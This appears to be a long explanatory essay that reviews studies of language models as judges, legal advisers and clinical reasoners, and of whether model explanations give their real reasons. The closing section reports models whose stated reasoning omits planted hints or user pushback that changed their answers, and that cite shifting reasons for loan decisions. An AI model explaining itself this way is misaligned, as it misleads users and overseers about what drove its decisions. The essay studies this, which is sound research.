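This argument assumes that whatever makes professionals better than students also explains why the two groups differed in this experiment. Judges may be better at running a trial and spotting a weak argument, but worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, experience made no detectable difference to how well judges used their discretion.

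The departures are arguably bias, because a defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether a lower court applied the law correctly. Likeability may properly affect a sentence, but a defendant should not lose an appeal that a more likeable one in the same legal position would win. Human departures from the rules can also be plainly unfair. After one shocking case, the bail judges became harsher towards non-white defendants but not white ones.

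One way to tell equity from bias is to ask whether the judge could state the reason openly and apply it to the next similar case. A judge can write that a rule against vehicles was never meant to stop ambulances, but could hardly write that she reversed a ruling because she felt sympathy for the defendant. By this test, the response to sympathy in the war crimes appeal looks more like bias. In the accident problem, some departures in South Dakota may have been a legitimate use of a flexible standard, but departures from Wyoming's rule are harder to defend. Posner also acknowledges that the judges made some factual and legal errors.

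None of this shows that GPT-4o would depart from a rule when it should. Ignoring an irrelevant detail is good judgment, but a model that considers only precedent will also ignore details that justify an exception, such as the ambulance. Researchers need cases in which following the law would be unjust to tell whether a model is using judgment or only following precedent.

### Law against justice

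*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on the conflict between law and justice, using short written cases (vignettes) and about 50,000 decisions. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The human participants balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

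A simpler vignette shows what balancing involves. It comes from Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. A restaurant has a rule, "No Dogs Permitted", which the owner introduced to stop pets disturbing customers. Derek, who is blind, comes in with a well-trained guide dog. He has broken the rule as written, but his dog threatens nobody's lunch. (Many countries' laws require restaurants to admit guide dogs, which the vignette leaves aside.)

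An invented second guest, Anna, brings a quiet pet dog because she likes its company. Her dog won't disturb anyone either. If the manager looks only at the rule, he must refuse both guests, and if he looks only at whether anyone will suffer today, he can admit both. A manager who weighs the rule against each guest's need for the dog has reason to admit Derek and refuse Anna. The rule still matters because other customers have left their dogs at home to comply with it, and Anna could easily do the same. Derek can't leave his dog at home without losing his independence, and that outweighs the rule.

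The right answer can also change by degrees. If the guide dog starts barking, the manager might move Derek to a corner table, which would protect the other customers without turning him away. But in the pattern Katz and Zamir found, the instruction alone determines the answer. A model that followed it would refuse both guests when told to apply the rule and admit both when told to be fair.

In Katz and Zamir's experiments, asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people. Related experiments at the same university concerned business partners in hardship. *AI and the Law*, from Bar-Ilan University, reports that people sometimes gave up a contractual right or shared the other side's loss, whereas GPT-4o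 almost never shared the loss and also treated strict enforcement as morally correct.

Nunes and colleagues found results that seem to suggest the opposite. They asked 115 people and repeated runs of several models whether characters like Derek had broken the rule. Every model's ratings depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. This held even for vignettes that the researchers wrote after the first four models' training data ended, so those models could not simply have memorized published answers. In a later experiment with Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, the correlation between a model's ratings and people's was typically about 0.91.

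Both sets of results can be true because the studies posed different questions. Nunes and colleagues asked what counts as breaking a rule, which the rule's purpose can help to answer. Katz and Zamir asked for a decision when the law and justice conflict. A model may use a rule's purpose to interpret it well and still apply the rule rigidly once it has interpreted it. Some of the rigidity may also come from the instructions, since the models Katz and Zamir tested largely did what the researchers told them to do. If so, an office could change the result by writing a better instruction, but it would first have to say how much each consideration should count.

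### Sentences close to the average

Sentencing calls for proportion more directly than deciding an appeal, because the judge chooses a number of years. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' sentences varied much less and were closer to the judges' average. On this basis, the study suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

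If judges' errors are independent, averaging their sentences cancels out many of them, so the average may be fairer than a sentence that depends on which judge is free that day. A defendant who gets twelve years when the judge in the next courtroom would have given four has a real grievance.

Closeness to the judges' average is an easy test for any program that gives steady answers. Suppose four judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 10 and 12 years in the same case. The average is 8 years, and the judges differ from it by a mean of 3. A program that always printed "9 years" would be only 1 year away, closer than any of the judges, without reading the case. The average also preserves any error the judges share. If they all sentence one kind of offender too harshly, a model that matches their average will too.

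The study's two cases are too few to show whether the models distinguish a serious crime from a slightly less serious one. A better test of proportion would change one fact, such as how badly the victim was hurt, and measure how much the sentence changed, which would also detect a program that always gives 9 years.

### Advice to break a contract

Legal advice can depend even more on the choice of model. Under a view associated with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a contract lets each side choose between performing and paying for the other side's loss. If a supplier gets a better offer and would still come out ahead after fully compensating the buyer, breaking the contract leaves everyone at least as well off. Critics reply that a promise is a moral commitment, and that paying damages doesn't make it right to break it.

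John Rizner and Matthew Krzus asked five models whether to break a contract and collected 158,388 recommendations. Rizner reports in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that, in the baseline condition, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100 per cent of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at an offer of about $2,001.

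The systems agreed on the facts but differed on what the economists' model of prediction and judgment calls payoffs. GPT-5's advice gave no visible weight to keeping a promise for its own sake, while Claude Opus 4.1's gave it a great deal. Rizner suggests that developers' safeguards may explain the difference. He works for Filevine, a legal software company that published the study as a working paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

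The models recommended breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, when the contract fixed the damages for breach in advance. Human subjects do the same in psychological experiments, perhaps because a stated price suggests that both sides expected someone might pay it. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of breach advice by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left GPT-5 at 100 per cent.

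### Why steadiness and disagreement both matter

Judges should give the same answer to the same facts, and human judges often don't. This consistency conflicts with proportion only when the facts change in a way that matters and the answer doesn't change. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco surveyed 500 people and 26 models on 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers were roughly in line with people's average for a reasonable amount, but varied much less. Patel and colleagues also found that models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. If a model always answers "24 hours", for example, it gives the same advice for a burst pipe as for a routine inspection.

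Some of that uniformity is unsurprising, since asking one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than like asking 20 people. The survey also didn't vary the circumstances, so it can't show whether the models would have adjusted to a burst pipe. But human disagreement can be useful evidence that a question is open, and one model's repeated answers hide that disagreement. When judges rule differently on similar cases, lawyers have a reason to appeal and higher courts have a reason to clarify the law. Offices that all use the same model also all make its mistakes.

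Models that answer consistently may still be biased. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that models gave more consistent verdicts than people but convicted in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for people. Both models and people showed a bias against white defendants. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers favoured the government and companies more than people's answers did. Repeating one prompt also does not show how a model would respond to another wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

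Disagreement between models causes a different problem for proportion. If one firm advises a client to break a contract and another advises him to keep it because the firms use different models, the difference has nothing to do with the reasons in his case. Human advisers disagree too, but a client who consults several lawyers will probably notice. A firm that uses one model sees only consistent advice and has no sign that a competitor's model would recommend the opposite. Rizner recommends checking important advice with several models. That would expose a disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the promise.

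### Cases without an agreed answer

A vignette with no agreed answer can still show what affects a decision, because researchers can change one detail and measure its effect more cleanly than in any real court. They can then compare how much the change affects models and how much it affects judges or laypeople, although the comparison doesn't show which group is right.

Ori Katz proposes five measures for evaluating language models as judges, Bar-Ilan University reports: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Consistency is the easiest to measure because it needs no correct answer. To measure bias and sensitivity, researchers must agree on which details should affect a decision. If sympathy does not affect a model's decisions, people who think it should will see a lack of sensitivity, while others will see a lack of bias.

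Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, so nobody can settle its meaning just by finding out how ordinary people, or models trained on their writing, would use it. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three kinds of case that force a judge to engage with contested values. The facts may be new to the law, the law may be too imprecise to decide the case, or the judge may have to weigh considerations that share no common measure. GPT-5's perfect score on the accident problem is little evidence of how it would handle such cases, because the researchers had already decided what South Dakota's standard required.

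Vignettes also barely test whether a model can notice which facts matter, because a researcher has already chosen the relevant ones and written them up in a few paragraphs. The caseworker in the invented case has to notice a remark about an uncle at the end of a telephone call. Longer tasks can expose weaknesses that short ones hide. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a judgment. One examiner said of a model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models' factual accuracy averaged 72 per cent, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40 per cent of the time.

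### Newer models on real criminal cases

Developers have since released successors to the models in Posner and Saran's and Katz and Zamir's experiments. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, do not repeat those experiments, but they test models from 2026 on the same conflict. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and text, and used 128 of them for the evaluation. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the one the court actually gave, one that applies the statute rigidly whatever the circumstances, and one that argues from the story without proper legal grounds. The researchers then recorded which of the three each model's outcome came closest to. The numbers of cases, calculated from their percentages, are as follows:

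| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that when the commercial models (the first four in the table) make errors, they tend to fall back on the statute's default outcome, while the other three tend to rely on unsupported grounds. But the commercial models made no more of these rigid, default-outcome errors than the others did, and most made fewer. Their errors tend to be rigid because they made so few of the other kind. For GPT-5.6, the pattern is based on only eight errors in total.

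GPT-5.6 gave exactly the court's sentence in 85 per cent of cases, which is remarkable for a decision on which judges often differ. The results are much better than Katz and Zamir's would suggest, but the task was easier in one respect, because each model received comparable precedents showing how courts had balanced the law against similar circumstances. The researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes, but the recordings were public, so the models may have recognized some of the cases.

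The scoring also counts human departures from rules as equity rather than bias, because it treats the court's actual decision as the balanced one. If a judge was lenient because she liked the defendant, a model that matched her sentence would earn credit, and a model that gave the sentence she should have given would be marked as rigid.

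## Language models tested on clinical decisions under uncertainty

Doctors learn the facts of a case one at a time, and many turn out not to matter, whereas legal vignettes usually come with the relevant facts already picked out. Medical educators test how well students weigh new information by giving them a new fact and asking how much it should change their minds. Researchers now give the same test to language models.

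### How the script concordance test works

In medical psychology, a *script* is a doctor's organized knowledge of how an illness usually looks and develops. The *script concordance test* measures how closely someone's reading of new facts matches that of experienced doctors. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give a sample case in which a 63-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with weakness on her left side. One of the questions about her works like this:

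1. The examinee reads a hypothesis, which is that she has had a stroke.
2. The examinee then reads a new fact, which is that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day.
3. The examinee rates the effect of the fact on the hypothesis, from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (neither more nor less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain).

Oestrogen pills can raise the risk of stroke, so medical texts often mention the two together. But very little of the hormone in a cream reaches the bloodstream, which is a good reason to answer 0.

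The answer key comes from a panel. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends having 10 to 20 experienced doctors take the test separately. The panel's most popular answer earns 1 point. Any other answer earns the number of doctors who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If 12 of 20 doctors choose 0 on the oestrogen question, 6 choose +1 and 2 choose −1, an examinee gets 1 point for 0, 0.5 for +1, 0.17 for −1 and nothing for −2 or +2. The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage.

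Writers of ordinary exams discard questions that divide the experts. The script concordance test includes some of these questions because they better distinguish experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. In Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues' *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), students averaged 51.6, residents (doctors training in the specialty) 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Nobody scores 100 in practice, since that would require giving the majority's answer to every question.

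### Facts that should change nothing

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave the test to language models. They collected 750 questions from 10 sets covering several specialties, and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and the published version covered ten. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8 per cent. GPT-4o scored 63.9, o1-preview 58.2, DeepSeek R1 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

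The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an article based on an interview with McCoy, reports that 30 per cent of the questions contained an irrelevant fact, like the oestrogen cream, and that the models treated these facts as significant about 90 per cent of the time. The exact figure deserves some caution because it comes from a press account. But PcMED Project quotes the paper as finding that models favoured extreme changes of belief and failed to recognize when new information should change nothing.

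Noticing what matters includes not flagging unimportant details. A model that treats nearly every detail in the caseworker's file as important would probably flag the uncle's Friday visits, but it would also flag the boy's new haircut, so the caseworker would learn little from either warning.

Training models to reason at length before answering did not reliably help. The best model, o3, had this training, but so did o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which both scored below the older GPT-4o. PcMED Project reports that reasoning models overused the strongest answers. This may be because a model that writes out an argument about every fact will usually find something to say about it. Clinicians who too often overrule a formula make a similar mistake when they build a story around an unusual detail.

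Models may lose some points because of the scale. Lubarsky and colleagues found that both doctors and students tend to avoid −2 and +2, so a model that picks the right direction but the strongest answer may earn nothing. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* describes a proposal to use three points instead of five, because experts misunderstand the longer scale. With three points, models would no longer lose points for exaggeration, but they would still lose them for treating the cream as evidence of a stroke.

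### Whether the panel is right

Members of a panel can share an error, just as judges can. If most of them overreact to a borderline blood test, a model that correctly ignores the result will lose points. Scores rise with clinical training, but this doesn't prove that the panel is right, because residents learn their seniors' conventions along with their skills.

Panels can also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second group of doctors rescored 30 cases that expert panels had already scored. For lists of possible diagnoses, agreement between the two groups' scores was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That study used a different kind of test, but it shows how much a result can depend on which doctors do the scoring.

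The scoring has another weakness. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated the score an examinee would get by answering 0 to every question. It was 52.2 on the radiation oncology test, slightly above the students' average, and 53.2 and 51.7 on two other tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1 on different questions, so the comparison is loose, but a score in the low fifties is clearly poor evidence of skill.

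These objections weaken the claim that attending physicians reason better than models, since part of the gap could reflect convention. They weaken the finding about irrelevant facts less, because anyone can check a doctor's reason for saying that an oestrogen cream doesn't point to a stroke, whether or not most colleagues agree.

### Updating on real patients

Researchers do not need a panel when later events show whose estimate was closer. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom eventually needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current record alone and once with its own previous estimate added.

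Seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46 per cent of cases and more accurate in 30 per cent. When the researchers then kept the current record fixed and raised only the previous estimate from 10 to 90 per cent, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average.

Some of this would be sensible in a doctor. If a colleague put the risk at 90 per cent, she should probably raise her own estimate, because the colleague may have seen something she hasn't. But in this experiment the researchers made the number up. In ordinary use the number would be the model's own earlier guess, so an error on Monday could still distort the estimate on Wednesday.

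The model responded in the right direction to changes in the patient's breathing, and more strongly when the change was larger. It also reacted more to worsening than to improvement. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. This imbalance remained for moderate and strong changes after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for the fact that a low estimate has little room to fall. A doctor may have good reason to fear missing a decline more than overreacting to one. In the threshold formula, that fear belongs in the harm assigned to a miss. If it also inflates the probability, a doctor who applies her usual threshold counts it twice.

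Unlike McCoy's models, this model did not change its estimate when the researchers added neutral facts. The two results are compatible if the neutral facts were easy to dismiss, since a fact that seems relevant, like the oestrogen cream, is harder to dismiss.

The main model, Qwen3-8B, is small and did poorly even without seeing its previous estimate. Its *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and what happened, was 0.281 in that condition, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50 per cent" every time. Seeing the previous estimate also increased the average error in the seven other models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by as little as 0.4 points in one case, but all of them were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The study gives good reason to check whether a hospital's model sees its own earlier estimates, though it is a poor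 guide to how much harm they would do in a stronger model.

### Keeping several diagnoses open

A *differential diagnosis* is a list of the conditions that could explain what a doctor knows so far. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases from a medical manual. Each case started with the patient's history, examination and laboratory results, followed by questions about the differential, further tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that every model failed more than 80 per cent of the differential questions and fewer than 40 per cent of the final diagnosis questions.

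The differential, or list of possible diagnoses, tests whether a model suspects the right condition before a result confirms it, which a correct final answer may not show. Suppose a man has sudden chest pain, which could come from a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. By the end of a written case, a scan has shown the tear, and naming it takes little more than reading the result. But a real patient gets that scan only if someone first suspects a tear. A clinician who settles on a clot too early might also give him a blood thinner, which could kill him if his aorta is torn.

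Still, the failure rates make the difference look much larger than it is. A model passed a question only if it selected every correct option and no incorrect one, which is harder when the list is long. If a model judges each option correctly 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will fail 39 per cent of questions with 3 options and 80 per cent of questions with 10, though it judges the options equally well in both. Overall accuracy, which evidently included partial credit, ranged from 81 to 90 per cent. Differentials were still a real weakness, with question-level accuracy about 21 percentage points below that for final diagnoses in the researchers' statistical model.

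Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rates alone can't show this, because listing too many diagnoses counts as a failure just as listing too few does. The study also didn't test any doctors, so it can't show that they would have done better.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested how well three models kept phrases such as "possible pneumonia" when they handled clinical documents. The models often preserved the original degree of uncertainty less than half the time. If a summary turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", the next doctor to read it may not consider other diagnoses.

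Newer models generally did better in Rao and colleagues' study. The leading group included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the study's combined score, against 0.67 for the others. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so a hospital that turned them on might get better answers. Neither this study nor McCoy's covers the several stronger models that developers have released since.

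### When models beat doctors

Models have outperformed physicians on other tests. In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* of OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored below GPT-4o on the script concordance test. Its cases included 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model's differential included the correct diagnosis 78.3 per cent of the time. On a standard rubric for clinical reasoning, the model earned a perfect score in 78 of 80 cases, significantly better than residents and attending physicians. Doctors judged its choice of the next test exactly right in 87.5 per cent of cases.

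According to NEJM Journal Watch, Google's AMIE system listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted doctors did on more than 300 diagnostic puzzles, even though the doctors had test results and AMIE had only the history of the illness.

Different scoring rules explain much of the conflict between Brodeur's study and that of Rao and colleagues. Brodeur's study counted a differential diagnosis as successful if it included the right disease anywhere on the list, so extra suggestions were not penalized. In Rao's study, a single wrong addition made the answer a failure. A model that produces long, well-informed lists will therefore score very well in Brodeur's study and poorly in Rao's. Doctors need something in between, because leaving out a torn aorta can be fatal, but a list of 30 diseases doesn't show which test to order first.

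allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, makes a similar criticism of the study's most quoted result, 89 per cent for the model against 34 per cent for physicians on decisions about treatment and care. The rubric awarded points for 22 items and took none away for unnecessary or wrong tests. A doctor who gave a short, focused plan could therefore lose to a model that mentioned everything. This doesn't show that the model's plans were bad, but a rubric without penalties can't measure proportion, since ordering too much is one of the main ways to get it wrong.

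The criticism applies less to the results on test selection, because the doctors assessed whether the choice was right and a long list would not have helped. The rubric for clinical reasoning measures how well someone documents their reasoning, which is what language models do best.

### Transfuse or wait

Some clinical decisions have no agreed answer even when every fact is known. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases on which hospital doctors are known to differ. They gave each case to six models, five times per model, in spring 2025.

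| Decision | Models mostly for | Models mostly against | Least consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a heart failure patient whose haemoglobin is just below the usual cutoff | 4 | 2 | 3 of 5 answers alike |
| Restart a blood thinner two days into a hospital stay for a bleeding ulcer | 3 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Send home a recovering pneumonia patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly | 3 | 3 | 4 of 5 |
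| Give a short-acting blood thinner while the usual one is paused for a procedure | 1 | 5 | 3 of 5 |

When a model chooses between two options five times, at least three of its answers must agree. In every case except the pneumonia patient's, the least consistent model had only that minimum of three matching answers. Five tries are also too few to establish that a model is consistent, because one that gives the same advice 80 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row about a third of the time.

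In the first case, models that recommended a transfusion relied on the cutoff of 7 grams per decilitre, and the patient was at 6.9. Those that recommended waiting cited his stability and the risk that extra fluid could strain his heart. Both groups had the same facts but weighted them differently. In the third case, part of the disagreement arose because Gemini 2.0 Flash misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. It did so consistently and gave the same advice all five times.

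Consistency was also a poor guide to quality in other ways. OpenEvidence, a medical model that gave short, confident instructions, was the most consistent system, but it was the only one that omitted a drug to protect the stomach in the ulcer case. Grok 3 was among the least consistent, but in the fourth case it was the only one that identified the patient's stroke risk as higher than that of the people in the main trial on the question. A doctor needs that detail to judge whether the usual evidence applies to this patient, even if she rejects Grok's recommendation.

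If the risks of a stroke and of another bleed are nearly balanced, either choice may be reasonable, and a model whose answers vary reflects this better than one whose answer is always "restart". But a doctor who asks once sees only one answer. Landon and colleagues found that none of the models' answers explicitly stated how uncertain these cases were, though some included cautious wording such as "I might hold off". They counted "I would lean toward" and "I would definitely" as the same recommendation, which may overstate how much the models differed.

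Landon and colleagues suggest asking a model more than once or consulting several models. A doctor who did this would see that the ulcer case is a close call, but she wouldn't learn how the patient weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of another bleed. That preference could change the threshold for restarting the drug, as it does for people deciding whether to take a heart drug. The vignette doesn't include it, and the study's format didn't allow follow-up questions.

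## Whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons

When six language models disagreed about giving blood to a heart failure patient, those in favour cited his haemoglobin of 6.9, just below the usual cutoff of 7. That reason is medically sound, but it may not be what produced the recommendation. The same models might still recommend blood for a patient with a reading of 7.1.

A written explanation can be a *justification*, giving considerations in favour of the decision, however it was reached. It can be a *true report* of what led to the decision. It can also be a *commitment* to treat similar cases the same way and to change the result if the reason turns out to be false. An explanation can be one of these without being another. For example, a judge may not realize that her bad mood affected a ruling, but lawyers can still hold her to her written reasons in the next case.

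Answerability requires more than a justification. The mother in the invented case can dispute the paragraph about her eviction, but if the eviction played no part in the recommendation, she gains nothing by winning the argument. She also needs a true report of the model's reasons, so that she knows what to dispute, and a commitment that her reply can change the recommendation.

### How models rate news sites

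*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that introduced the term *Epistemia*, which looked for the criteria behind models' ratings. The researchers gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against set standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32 per cent of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent.

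Other results suggest that the models reached these ratings by a different method from NewsGuard's staff. When the researchers gave the models only a site's web address, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When the researchers asked which homepage words had been critical to a rating, the models often listed "trump" and "biden" for unreliable sites.

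A smaller experiment compared how people and software agents assess news outlets. Fifty people without training in the task, and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and read an Italian outlet's homepage and up to two articles. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

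*The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University's press release about the study, says that models use word associations and "not critical reasoning". The paper's abstract says that they *may* rely on such associations, but its conclusions also state this as fact. The evidence supports only the more cautious claim. The keywords are weak evidence because the models wrote them on request as explanations, and it is an open question whether such explanations reveal the process behind them. A human expert might also write "conspiracy" beside a site that promotes conspiracy theories.

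The result with web addresses is more informative. A person who knows an outlet's reputation can also rate it by name, and reputation is real evidence. But if a model rates outlets nearly as well without the homepage, there is reason to doubt its list of the homepage words that were critical to its rating.

The comparison with people is less informative than it seems. Professional fact-checkers look into who owns a site, so in this respect the agents resembled experts more than the participants did. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. The political skew may mean that the models rely on a misleading cue, which would be bad judgment rather than no judgment. The fire commanders Gary Klein studied also relied on learned associations, but good ones.

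### Planting a hint

To find out whether something influenced an answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with language models in 2023, and later studies use much the same test:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask the question again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
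3. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Turpin et al. tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with prompts containing cues that pointed to a particular answer. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned these cues, although cues pointing to wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

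Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models. One question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, a model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the cue was that the professor favoured the Hohokam, one response said that it should respect the professor's choice. Another didn't mention the professor and falsely claimed that the Hohokam were associated with the mound builders.

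DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where it switched, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's equivalent model without the reasoning training. The rate depended heavily on the cue:

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| A black square beside one option, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% |
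| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| The user objects and asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The last row matters most for an office because a caseworker who questions a recommendation may get a different one, with new reasons and no sign that her question caused the change.

Training may partly explain why models don't mention a cue that changed their answer. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to grade pairs of responses as a stand-in for the automated graders that developers use in training, and it preferred the responses that left out the cue. A grader that sees only one response can't tell that the model switched its answer, and may mistake an honest mention of the cue for confusion. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers had no access to the real graders.

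Later studies found similar gaps. A 2025 Anthropic study, using a different set of hints, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended that study to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

Young also compared the models' intermediate reasoning with their final answers. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. The first figure probably overstates how often the models acknowledged the hint's influence, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it affected the answer. Even so, people who read only the final answer are likely to miss a good deal of what the reasoning shows. The results also depend on the scoring method,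 since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Hints towards a wrong answer can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), they cut accuracy from 89 to 20 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus, from 91 to 26 per cent for ChatGPT 5, and from 87 to 13 per cent for Gemini Pro 2.5. Claude did not acknowledge the wrong hint in 49 cases, and it gave the hinted answer in about 80 per cent of those cases.

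Following a hint can be sensible, because a professor's opinion is evidence. But leaving the hint out of the explanation is a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion. If the caseworker types that she is inclined to investigate, and the model recommends an investigation but cites only the eviction, she may mistake her own view for independent confirmation.

### Influences that nobody planted

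In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated influences on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, which are more realistic than tests where a black square marks the right answer. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers then looked for attributes that shifted a tested model's decisions but that the model cited in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

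They found such attributes in all seven models they tested, with effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, but the debts can't fully explain either decision, because the model gave them a different weight each time.

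Most decisions did not change, and the paired applications may have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend. Their scoring is also generous in one respect, because it counts a model as citing an attribute even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, the most open of the seven models by this measure, sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that remark would be false.

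### Incomplete or false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation may omit a hint because it is incomplete rather than false. A few paragraphs can't describe everything that happens in a large network.

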